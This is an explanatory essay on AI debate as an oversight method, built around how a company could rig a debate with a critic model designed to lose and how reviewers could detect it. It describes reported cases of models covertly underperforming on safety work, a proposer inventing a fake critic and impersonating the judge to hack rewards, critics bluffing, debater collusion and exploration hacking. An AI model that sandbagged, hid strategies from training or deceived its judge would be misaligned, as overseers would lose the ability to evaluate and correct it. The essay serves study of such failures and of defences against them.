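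This comparison can reveal reduced effort even if nobody knows how well the model could do at its best. The motive was harder to establish. The gap was still 4.7 percentage points after the researchers removed open refusals and cases where the model's reasoning stated an intention to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points when they also removed every case where the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI researcher who saw no evidence of a strategy and thought the model might find the tasks questionable without wanting to refuse openly.

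A reviewer could try something similar by giving the company's second model the same test report twice, once under the company's name and once under a competitor's. If the model mentioned the missing tests only under the competitor's name, it could find the gap and was treating the company differently. If it didn't mention them either time, the reviewer still wouldn't know whether it couldn't find the gap or had instructions to argue weakly whatever the product.

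## Rewards and training that make both debaters try to win

A reviewer who can't tell whether a debater is holding back would be better off with a debater that has no reason to hold back. AI developers can try to train such debaters with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In debate, the score depends on whether the judge sides with the debater.

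### Constant-sum reward

Under a constant-sum reward, the two debaters' rewards always add up to the same total. With a total of 1, if one side receives *r*, the other receives 1 − *r*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge gives eight separate verdicts on each debate, and *r* is the share that favours the proposer. If six favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Subtracting a half from each reward makes the game zero-sum without changing which strategies are best.

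Suppose the company trained its second model as a critic under this scheme. The critic might win one verdict in eight by complaining that 3,000 test programs would have been better than 2,000, for a reward of 0.125. It might win six in eight by pointing out that the tests left out programs that handle passwords, for a reward of 0.75. Training would then make the critic raise the second objection more often. Training also discourages losing on purpose, because a critic gets less reward each time it does so.

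This comparison is fairest when both objections respond to the same argument. The Google DeepMind researchers did this by keeping the debate the same up to a certain turn and having the model write several versions of that turn. They then adjusted the model based on how well each version did.

One model played both roles, so its combined reward was the same whoever won. A model that maximized only the combined reward would have no incentive to hold a real debate rather than a rigged one. However, the training scored each turn only by the reward for the role taking that turn, so it could reinforce a strong critique even though the critique lowered the proposer's reward by as much as it raised the critic's.

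### Collusion and honest defeat

Other reward schemes can give debaters a reason to cooperate. In the model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, each debater answers a question with a number between 0 and 1, then reveals facts to the judge. If the answers are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and the judge ends up believing *b*, the first debater receives

|*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|,

and the second receives the negative of this. With answers of 0.9 and 0.2 and a final belief of 0.7, the first debater gets 0.3 and the second gets −0.3.

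Suppose the designer rewarded each debater only for how close its own answer was to the judge's final belief. Both debaters could give the same false answer, reveal only facts that support it, and receive the highest possible reward. Under the zero-sum rule, either debater could do better by giving a different answer and revealing the facts the other had left out.

The paper describes the bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". It suggests the bargain could arise if both debaters earn a reward when both answers look good, or if both lose reward when a debate is inconclusive. The paper does not test this conjecture.

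A debater with the right answer can lose even if it tries its hardest. In the same model, a debate reaches the truth if each side has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact, but with one turn too few, it can end far from the truth. Suppose a claim is true only if twenty separate facts all hold, the judge thinks each fact has an even chance of being true, and each debater has ten turns. The honest debater confirms ten of the facts while its opponent talks about something irrelevant. The judge should then give the claim a probability of only 1 in 1,024, although it is true.

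Debaters that argue imperfectly may also produce new kinds of fallacy. The paper adds that a losing player may complicate the game on purpose, hoping for a lucky result, as people sometimes do in Go. A confusing argument can therefore come from a debater that is trying hard to win.

### A proposer that invented its own opponent

The Google DeepMind experiment, published in August 2026, compared training with and without a critic. The proposer solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether its final answer was right. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the proposer and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

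To measure reward hacking, in which a model learns to fool the judge instead of doing the task better, the researchers tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. The top of this fraction is

(right answers approved × wrong answers rejected) − (wrong answers approved × right answers rejected).

The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It can fall when a proposer gets wrong answers approved or when a critic gets right answers rejected.

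Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The proposer had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and in almost all cases when training was 60% complete. It also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

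One of these solutions concerned the order in which a secretary types letters. The proposer answered 128 after wrongly assuming that, after lunch, the secretary must start with the last letter to arrive. It then wrote comments in which an imaginary critic named Bob found no flaws and an imaginary judge called the logic clean. The real judge approved the answer. No critic took part in this run, and the proposer probably invented one because its instructions mentioned an opponent named Bob.

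So the proposer had invented a weak opponent, and training had rewarded it for doing so. A company that trains a model to convince a reviewer might produce the same kind of behavior even if it never meant to rig a debate.

### What changed when a critic trained too

The proposer did not develop the same hacking behaviour when a critic trained alongside it, though it still used shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. A run trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

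The gain at the peak is small, and the researchers put more weight on the finding that accuracy afterwards held up with a critic and declined without one. This matters for questions with no answer key, because a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

Some of the difference may have come from slower training. When the researchers trained with a critic, they cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of that training went into the proposer's solutions. A proposer that changes more slowly may take longer to learn to hack the judge. The results come from four training runs with a critic and three without, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

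The critic learned to find real gaps in the proposer's reasoning. In one debate, the proposer claimed to have found the smallest value of an expression, but had used a boundary case that no permitted numbers could reach. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words. The judge checked the point and rejected the answer.

It also learned to quibble, for instance about whether a problem allowed complex numbers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Under one set of instructions, it was supposed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while under another it was supposed to present the strongest evidence against the proposer. It ended up behaving the same way under both, because the reward for winning outweighed the instructions.

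This is good evidence that training can overcome a critic's reluctance to attack. But the trained critic will object to right answers as well as wrong ones, so the presence of an objection is less informative and the judge has to look at its content. The judge did this successfully in a debate about a geometric sequence. The critic accused the proposer of contradicting itself, and the judge worked through the problem, found no contradiction and approved the answer.

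In preliminary runs, the researchers also tried frozen critics, which did not learn during training. The results were similar to having no critic, or worse. Runs that allowed draws did no better. The researchers conclude that the critic must train alongside the proposer. They give no figures for these runs, but the result is plausible because a frozen critic keeps the same weaknesses, which the proposer can learn to exploit. The researchers did not set out to make the critics weak, but a company that wanted a weak critic could get one by freezing it and continuing to train the proposer.

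### Critics told to mislead the judge

The experiment also included debaters instructed to deceive, which makes it unusually relevant to stacked debates. In some runs, the researchers told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong answer. In others, they also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion by defending a wrong solution or inventing a flaw in a correct one.

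At first, the proposer followed its instructions, sometimes clumsily. In one case it wrote, in text the judge could read, that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. The critic was vague and pedantic, often missed blatant errors, and sometimes conceded that obviously faulty mathematics was correct. These early debates closely resembled stacked debates, in which one side defends a false answer and the other won't expose it.

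Training made the proposer stop following the instruction to be wrong. Its behaviour became indistinguishable from that of a proposer with ordinary instructions, and its accuracy rose to a similar peak. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

By late in training, the critic was bluffing and inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge often believed it. The judge's verdicts were less reliable than with an ordinary critic, although the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

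The reward explains much of this. When the proposer was wrong, following the misleading instruction meant helping it win, which would have reduced the critic's reward. When the proposer was right, the instruction and the reward both favoured attacking it. Training therefore gave the critic an incentive to stop helping a wrong proposer, but not to stop dishonestly attacking a right one.

The researchers tested misleading critics only with a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in under fifty words. Critics with ordinary instructions also bluffed with this judge, for example by making up quotations from the solution, so the bad instructions may account for only part of the dishonesty. A stronger judge might have rejected more of the bluffs, making them less rewarding.

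When the proposer could reply, the weakened judge focused more on the mathematics, and its verdicts lost reliability more slowly. The proposer's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy in shorter debates before the normal judge. But the replies were often unpleasant to read, with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

These results suggest that a constant-sum reward can train models to ignore an instruction to lose. However, the researchers call prompted misalignment a relatively mild test, and leave bad behaviour learned in earlier training to future work. The models also had the same instructions throughout training, so they had many chances to learn that following them reduced their reward. The experiment doesn't show what a fully trained critic would do if a company gave it a new instruction to lose just before a debate.

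### Critics that win too easily

Making a critic try harder can also turn the proposer into the weak side. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's tendency to favour long answers. Its objections grew much longer, and it soon won almost every debate.

The proposer was trying to win, and its solutions may often have been right, but it was still likely to lose. This weakness was accidental. It also makes training less useful, because if the proposer loses almost every time, its better and worse solutions earn nearly the same reward.

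The researchers fixed the problem by limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing its reward in proportion to any excess. The three limits gave similar results. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The researchers think debate training will usually teach models to hack the judge unless developers add restrictions like these.

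*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts these results with a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the proposer became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve and judge before training, and this may explain the difference.

A word limit can make a critic look weaker than it is, because a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain and the critic would have to leave out half the explanation. The company could use the limit to rig its debate, by giving the second model enough words to raise the problem with passwords but not enough to show why it matters.

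A critic with a low win rate may also look weaker than it is because the judge does not respond to good arguments. The researchers trained one critic to label answers as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well, but another trained to persuade the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

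### Strategies that training never sees

In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids some strategies during training. This works because a reward can reinforce only what the model does. If the company's second model never mentions passwords during training, it never receives the higher reward for doing so.

Suppose that a model raises a particular objection with probability *p* in each of *n* training debates. The chance that it raises the objection at least once is

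1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a thousand, the objection is almost certain to appear at least once in 10,000 debates, but if *p* is one in a million, the chance is only about 1%. A model can therefore keep an argument out of training by using it rarely enough, even if the argument would earn a high reward.

Such training may appear to have succeeded because rewards rise and then level off, just as they would if both debaters had found their best strategies. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the critic's reward levelled off fairly early, although the separate labelling test showed that the model could still learn to recognise more errors. The researchers attribute the early plateau to the judge and do not suggest that the critic was hiding anything. But the example shows that a model whose reward has stopped rising may still have abilities it isn't using.

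Buhl and colleagues make this problem central to their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. To argue that debate has made the agent honest, a developer must show that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by switching to any other strategy.

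The developer must show that strong strategies exist which the debaters can compute in practice, and that training is likely to find them, as well as showing that small changes bring no improvement. A critic that always raises feeble objections might gain nothing from rewording them, even though a completely different objection would win easily. Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main reason training might fail to find strong strategies, but admit that this is mostly a hunch.

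They therefore require an exploration guarantee, evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards by avoiding some strategies. For the company's second model, the developer could provide this by showing that no available objection would have won much more often than the ones the model made. The developer would not need to prove what the model intends.

They list several possible ways to get this evidence. A trusted model could write many arguments and pick the best, which would set a minimum for what the debater should be able to discover. If the trusted model found the objection about passwords and the second model never did, the developer would have reason to worry. The developer could also train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or examine the debater's internal workings.

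They also propose holding the proposer fixed and training the critic further against it. If the proposer's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back strategies that would have protected it. But the reward might also stay high because the critic is holding back. The test is more convincing if the developer has independent evidence that the critic is exploring properly.

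Buhl and colleagues expect a robust guarantee to need new techniques for studying a model's internals. The failures in the auditing game give little reason to think this will be easy.

The argument from Buhl and colleagues also requires the human judgments behind the reward to be right often enough, and to have no consistent biases that a debater could exploit. And the debate must deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a mistake that neither side has enough computing power to find. An honest opponent can't refute such an argument, so the opponent may look weak despite trying its hardest. They hope a new form of debate can avoid this problem, but conclude that their safety case is not strong with current techniques.

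### Aims outside the debate

A constant-sum reward sets the debaters against each other only as far as the reward itself is concerned. Suppose a critic also cares about something outside the debate, such as getting the company's product approved, and that full approval is worth *b* to it on the same scale as the reward. If *r* is the proposer's reward, the critic's total is

(1 − *r*) + *br* = 1 + (*b* − 1)*r*.

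If *b* is less than 1, the critic does better by winning. If *b* is greater than 1, it does better when the proposer wins, even though the official rewards are perfectly opposed.

Training would still discourage a critic from losing for this reason, because the reward would not include the outside aim. The greater risk is a critic that argues well throughout training and starts losing when the result matters. Buhl and colleagues would keep training the system while it is in use, so that it always faces the same pressure. They limit this to low-stakes settings, where a few bad answers can't cause serious harm before training corrects them. A reviewer who approves a product after one debate may not have that protection, because a single wrong verdict could cause serious harm.

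The judge may also have outside aims, and constant-sum rewards do not set the judge against either debater. Buhl and colleagues expect to use an AI model that imitates human judges, and they warn that it might misrepresent the humans' judgments, possibly in collusion with the system in training.

An organiser who chooses the debaters has simpler ways to weaken one side. A finished model does not change in response to the result of a debate, so announcing that it will receive 1 − *r* may not affect how it argues. The company could also train its critic properly but use an early version in the debate, and still truthfully tell the reviewer that it trained the critic to win. Critics in the Google DeepMind experiment often conceded early in training. Having different versions debate each other could reveal the difference, but only if the reviewer has access to them.

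Milgrom and Roberts's argument depends on opposed interests. Training can help create these between two models, but not between a company and a critic that the company selects, instructs and can replace.

### Whether competition makes arguments worse

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that rewarding debaters for winning can produce debates that give the judge no information. They treat debate as a form of cheap talk, in which what a debater says affects its reward only through the verdict. This can lead to what economists call a babbling equilibrium, where the judge ignores both sides because neither is informative, and neither has a reason to be informative because the judge ignores them.

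The judge's odds then don't change, as they didn't with the rigged opponent in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, even though both debaters here are trying to win.

Chen and colleagues also found that competitive debate did poorly in practice. They had pairs of models look for errors in another model's answers and scored them with a measure that penalises missed errors more than false alarms. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model working alone. The debaters misrepresented the task and made overconfident claims. When the researchers instead asked models to reach a consensus, a strong model sometimes gave up a correct answer to agree with a weaker one, which is another way a capable side can become weak without anyone intending it.

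Their alternative is collaborative debate, in which both debaters try to give the judge useful information. Each is told to fill gaps in the other's case, accept the other's correct points and look for faults in its own reasoning. A program checks that quotations are exact. This was the only form of debate in their comparison that, on average, beat the better single model at finding errors.

Chen and colleagues' theory also ranks collaborative debate above competitive debate, but the comparison is uneven because it uses the equilibrium that is worst for the judge in competitive debate and the one that is best for the judge in collaborative debate. They describe the competitive result as a worst case and accept that it is compatible with studies in which competitive debate helped.

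The Google DeepMind results are evidence that competition need not end in babbling. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable when a competing critic joined the training, and some of the critic's objections identified real mistakes. One likely reason is that the judge can check a mathematical objection. If the judge will verify that a step is wrong, a critic that knows about the mistake can win by pointing it out, so it no longer does best by saying nothing informative.

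This reply has limits. The critics also quibbled and bluffed, especially before the weakened judge, which supports part of the objection. The experiment compared a competing critic with no critic, and did not test a collaborative one. It also used mathematics, where checking is easier than it is for many claims about a product's safety.

Having debaters collaborate also causes problems when one side may be built to lose. In the theory, each debater's reward is how much information its message gives about the right answer. A trainer who doesn't know the right answer can't calculate this directly, and rewarding both debaters for seeming helpful could bring back the incentive to collude. The experiments relied on instructions to collaborate, which a planted debater could ignore.

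A planted debater might also be harder to notice in a collaborative debate, because if the company's second model accepted most of what the first one said, the reviewer might mistake this for cooperation. The method could still help the reviewer by asking the first model to look for faults in its own case, which gives it an explicit duty to mention the missing password tests. But the company also controls that model and could tell it to admit only minor faults.

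## Checks that expose an unequal contest

A reviewer who can't control how the company trains or instructs its models may still be able to change the debate. New rules can make it harder for a debater to dodge a question or invent evidence. The reviewer can also rerun the debate with the models' sides swapped, or with a different model on one side, to see whether the result changes.

### Cross-examining an earlier copy

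In late 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate tricky physics problems before judges who did not know the answers. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup*, their 2020 account of this work, that the dishonest debaters often escaped by being evasive. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then asked a new question to change the subject. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

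The researchers tried limiting each round to a single disputed claim from the round before, but dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words. One argued that when trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. The iceberg does push aside more water if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but the tub need not overflow. If the phrase also includes the trapped air, the iceberg doesn't push aside more water. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

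The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen what came later, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the current argument. If the copies consistently say that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from that meaning to the overflow. If their answers differ, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

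In theory, this extends the questions ideal debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. The argument depends on each debater knowing everything the other knows, and on the honest one using this knowledge to expose the other.

A debater built to lose wouldn't use cross-examination. The company's second model could make the first say whether the tests covered programs that handle passwords, but it has no reason to ask. The reviewer could instead question earlier copies of the second model, which would catch a debater that changed its story during the debate. But the company gave the second model its instruction before the debate began, so every copy has that instruction and can give the same incomplete answer.

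Barnes and colleagues also gave their judges instructions that would be dangerous in a rigged debate. They told judges that both debaters were trying their best and that one was completely honest, so any claim that both accepted was true. If the debaters had a chance to object to a claim and didn't, the judge was to assume that no obvious objection was worth accepting. A reviewer who followed these instructions would treat the second model's silence about passwords as proof that the tests had no such gap.

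The researchers knew that these assumptions could be false. They argued that this wouldn't matter for incentives, because if honesty beats dishonesty whenever one debater is honest, honesty is still the best strategy. That is a reasonable defence of a training rule, although they had not worked out how it would affect machine learning in practice. But a reviewer deciding about one product needs the assumptions to be true of the debate being reviewed.

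### Verified quotations

Checking quotations makes it harder for a debater to invent evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI models debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. A program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked exact matches as verified.

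Labelling quotations as verified or unverified helps only if the judge uses the labels. With its early instructions, the AI judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. The researchers discovered this by relabelling one side's verified quotations as unverified, which did not change the judge's accuracy. After they explained the labels more explicitly, accuracy fell when they relabelled the true side's quotations and rose when they relabelled the false side's. An organiser could run the same test on any judge before relying on verified evidence.

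A debater can still leave out the best evidence. Human judges in the study reached the wrong verdict in 12% of debates. In 67% of these, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly, often missing a passage that clearly supported its answer or disproved its opponent's claim. In 26% of them, it had not responded adequately to the opponent's arguments. These debaters had been told to win, so their mistakes were accidental. A debater built to lose could make the same mistakes on purpose, and all its quotations would still pass the check. For example, the company's second model could quote the test report word for word and not quote the list of programs.

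Weaker debaters tended to use shorter quotations and fewer verified ones, and they more often repeated or invented quotations. Counting verified quotations is therefore an easy way to look for a weak debater, but it will miss a debater who quotes plenty of accurate passages that don't hurt the opponent's case.

### Questions from the judge

There is little evidence that letting the judge ask questions helps expose an evasive debater. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than those who read a finished debate. AI judges were less accurate when another model questioned the debaters. The debaters rarely ignored questions, and failure to address the judge's concern contributed to only 5% of the wrong human verdicts in debates.

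Letting a judge question a lone consultant has given mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate with more rounds, perhaps because further questions made them less inclined to agree with the consultant. However, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, found that questioning worked worse than showing the judge a single argument, and even worse than leaving it to answer alone. They used a small judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and 100 school mathematics questions, so differences in judges and tasks may explain the disagreement.

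When human judges got a consultancy wrong in the study by Khan and colleagues, 74% of the time they had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues had found the same problem. The reviewer could fail in the same way when questioning the company's second model.

### Swapping sides

A side swap runs the debate again with each debater arguing the opposite answer. If the same debater wins both times, it is probably the stronger one. If the same answer wins both times, that answer is easier to defend, perhaps because it is true. (Reversing the order in which a judge reads the arguments is a different check, which tests the judge.)

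Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their skill, make it possible to calculate what a swap should reveal. The expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

A debater's expected win rate against an opponent depends only on the difference between their ratings. Debaters with equal ratings should each win half their debates, and a debater rated 200 points higher should win 76%.

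Suppose that defending the truth is worth 100 points and that one debater is 200 points stronger than the other. If the stronger debater always defends the true answer, it has a 300-point advantage and wins 85% of debates, so the judge is right 85% of the time and the debates look excellent. If the debaters swap sides, the stronger one still has a 100-point advantage and wins 64% of debates, so the judge is right only 36% of the time. With two equally strong debaters, the judge would be right 64% of the time whichever side each defended.

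A swap doesn't require an answer key. Each debater defends both answers, so an advantage from having the true answer helps both equally.

One swap is weak evidence, because either of two equal debaters could win twice by luck. In this example, a debater wins both debates 23% of the time if the two are equal and 54% of the time if it is 200 points stronger. If a reviewer begins with a 0.30 probability that the first model has this advantage, two wins should raise it only to 0.50. Over 20 unrelated questions, each argued both ways, the stronger debater should win about 30 of 40 debates. An equal debater would win at least that many about once in a thousand tries.

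### What cross-play can reveal

Cross-play extends this comparison to many opponents by having different debaters face one another. Khan and colleagues held a tournament with 20 debaters based on four models. Some debaters wrote several drafts of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. The debaters argued both sides of 291 questions, and the researchers calculated ratings from the results.

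The study set the rating of Claude 2.1 writing one draft to zero. Across three AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts had a rating of 141, Claude 2.1 choosing from four had 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 16 had −60. By the formula, the GPT-4-Turbo debater should beat the four-draft Claude debater 59% of the time and the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater 76% of the time. Separate ratings for the true and false sides showed that debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the true answer, and this advantage tended to be larger for stronger debaters.

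Two copies of one model can be badly mismatched if one gets more attempts than the other. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts beat GPT-3.5-Turbo writing a single draft 77% of the time. That win rate is equivalent to a gap of about 214 points, slightly more than in the invented example. The company could truthfully tell the reviewer that both debaters are the same model while giving one of them 16 attempts at every speech.

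A weaker judge can make the contest look more equal than it is. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, the debater with 16 drafts won only 64%, equivalent to a rating gap of about 102 points. Ratings from AI judges may also predict human judgments poorly. Human judges did about equally well whether they watched the Claude debater (rated 79) debate a copy of itself or the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater (rated −60) do the same. A reviewer should therefore measure the gap with both the judge who will give the real verdict and a stronger one.

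Cross-play can also expose a company that uses an early version of its critic. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes training a small Llama model to debate, then having versions from different stages of training argue both sides of each question. The final version won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before self-play training. But when each version debated a copy of itself, judges were only 4 percentage points more accurate with the final version. Testing an early critic against a copy of itself would therefore give little warning of how badly it would do against a fully trained opponent.

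### When an accurate judge is a bad sign

Judges' accuracy can rise because one side has stopped trying. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned a false answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. When the researchers gave these models advice on how to deceive, judges became more accurate, usually because the debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer.

For this reason, they tuned their debaters to win from both sides rather than to improve judge accuracy. Suppose truth is still worth 100 points and a debater always gives up when its answer is false. In debates between two copies of this debater, the judge is right every time, compared with 64% if neither copy gives up. But against an equally able opponent that argues its hardest for whichever answer it is assigned, the debater's overall win rate falls from 50% to 32%. A reviewer who measures only accuracy would therefore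 see the concessions as an improvement, even though they make the debater win less often.

Those concessions were accidental, since the researchers wanted both sides to fight. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing deliberate weakness. They gave one model many sets of debating instructions, held tournaments between them and had a model write new variants of the sets they kept. In most groups they kept the winners, but in a group called Inept they kept the poor performers.

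In an example run with a small model, the Inept group's average rating declined steadily and stayed below 300, while a group based on rational argument rose above 750. A gap of 450 points would mean the better group wins about 93% of the time. This suggests cross-play easily detects debaters that are poor at everything. But the test was easy, because Reedi and colleagues kept the Inept instructions that produced low ratings and did not select for hiding the weakness.

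### Weakness that stays on one side

A debater that loses on purpose only when it defends a particular answer is much harder to catch. The table compares four versions of the company's second model from the invented example. Each version debates an opponent of ordinary strength that always tries to win.

| The second model | Wins with the true answer | Wins with the false answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
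| Equally able and always trying | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| 200 points weaker | 36% | 15% | 26% |
| Gives up whenever its answer is false | 64% | 0% | 32% |
| Loses on purpose only when criticising the company's product | 64% on other topics | 36% on other topics | About 50% |

Suppose the reviewer tests the last version in 200 debates, and in five of them it has to criticise the product. It loses all five, though it would normally win two or three. Its overall win rate falls from 50% to just under 49%, and its Elo rating falls by about 9 points, changes far too small to distinguish from bad luck. An Elo rating combines performance on all questions into a single number, so it can hide a weakness that affects only one of them.

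Having the models swap sides on the company's claim might help expose the unequal contest. If the first model argues in earnest against the product after the swap, it may mention the missing password tests. But the company could instruct both models to argue weakly whenever they criticise the product. The side defending the product would then win both debates, just as it might if the claim were true.

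The same problem arises when the company handicaps a side instead of a model. It might give the full test report only to whichever model defends the product. After a swap, the other model receives the report, so the product wins again. A side swap exposes only handicaps that move with the debater, such as low ability or a general instruction to lose.

### An independent replacement

The remedy is to replace the debater on the suspect side with one the company didn't choose. The reviewer could give a model from another developer the full test report and the same word limit as the first model, and ask it for the strongest case against the product. Elasky and colleagues' audit of critics could help the reviewer choose a replacement that is good enough at finding faults.

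If the replacement points out that nobody tested the programs that handle passwords, the reviewer has a serious objection to check, regardless of why the original model didn't raise it. The discovery is also evidence of rigging. In the earlier calculation, an honest opponent of a false claim offers only weak objections 20% of the time, while a rigged one always does. If the objection proves the claim false, a reviewer who began with a 0.30 probability of rigging should raise it to 0.68. Some doubt remains because an honest model could also have missed the flaw.

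If the replacement finds nothing serious, that also supports the claim. A wary reviewer who saw only weak objections in the company's debate believed the claim with probability 0.68. If an independent opponent known to be honest also produces only weak objections, this should rise to 0.90, whereas a second debate with the company's own opponent raised it only to 0.73. These figures assume that the replacement is as likely to find a flaw as the honest opponent in the earlier calculation, and that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Models from different developers may still have learned from similar data and share a blind spot, so a human security expert might make a better replacement than another model.

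When a reviewer replaces the model arguing against the product, they should change as little else as possible. If the replacement also gets more words and a fuller report, any of the three changes could explain better objections. That may be acceptable if the reviewer only wants a sound decision about the product. To find out what was wrong with the original debate, the reviewer can first give the replacement exactly what the original model had, then run another debate with the full report.

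### What debate research should compare

Many researchers have tested debate against a form of consultancy in which the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Switching from this form of consultancy to debate changes several things at once, because the judge sees a case for each answer, can compare the two directly and can read rebuttals.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates the effects of these changes. Judges were right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant. Accuracy rose to 72% when a judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers combined the two assessments, and to 75% in double consultancy, where the judge saw both cases together. Debate, which added rebuttals, reached 77%. Double consultancy therefore closed seven points of the nine-point gap between ordinary consultancy and debate.

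Judges seem to have benefited mostly from seeing a case for each answer, and little from rebuttal. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were also about as useful to them as two-round debates. If this is true more generally, a weak side harms a debate mainly by failing to make its own case. In the company's debate, a strong statement about the missing password tests might help the reviewer more than skilful replies to all of the first model's arguments.

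The finding may not apply to better debaters, because these models were small and, as the researchers point out, may not have been meaningfully rebutting each other. Rebuttal could matter much more on questions where the decisive evidence is a mistake in the opponent's reasoning.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to using the judge's accuracy as the main measure. They imagine a judge that always believes an AI model, and the model chooses its own answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics questions, so a judge that always believed it would be very accurate. But the judge would provide no oversight, and its accuracy would collapse if the model began to lie.

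They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. The researcher runs the same procedure twice, with the model arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. Let *t* be the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the model defends it, and *f* the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the model defends that. The agent score difference is

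log *t* − log *f*.

If the judge believes the model with probability 0.8 when it tells the truth and 0.6 when it lies, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. For a judge that believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

This measure is well suited to detecting stacked debates. Suppose the company's first model always faces an opponent built to lose, and the judge believes it with probability 0.95 when it tells the truth and 0.90 when it lies. The difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is only 0.05. Against a capable opponent, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.2, for a difference of 1.39. The company could report excellent accuracy with the stacked set-up by showing the reviewer only debates in which its first model defended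 the truth. To calculate the score difference, it would also have to run debates in which that model lied.

In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a related version based on Brier scores, which avoids infinite values when a probability is zero. Debate gave truthful models a larger advantage than any other method they tested. The measure requires questions with known answers, so it can show that a procedure is lopsided in general, but not whether a particular debate about the coding assistant was lopsided.

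The result also depends on how well a model lies when instructed to. If it lies unconvincingly, the false side will be accidentally weak, so *f* will be low and the procedure will seem to reward honesty more than it does. Similarly, defences tested only against weak attackers can look stronger than they are.

### Patterns across organisers

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug company pays for a trial that compares its drug with a competitor's. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres and colleagues examined head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs. The overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the trials sponsored by a drug company. Trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

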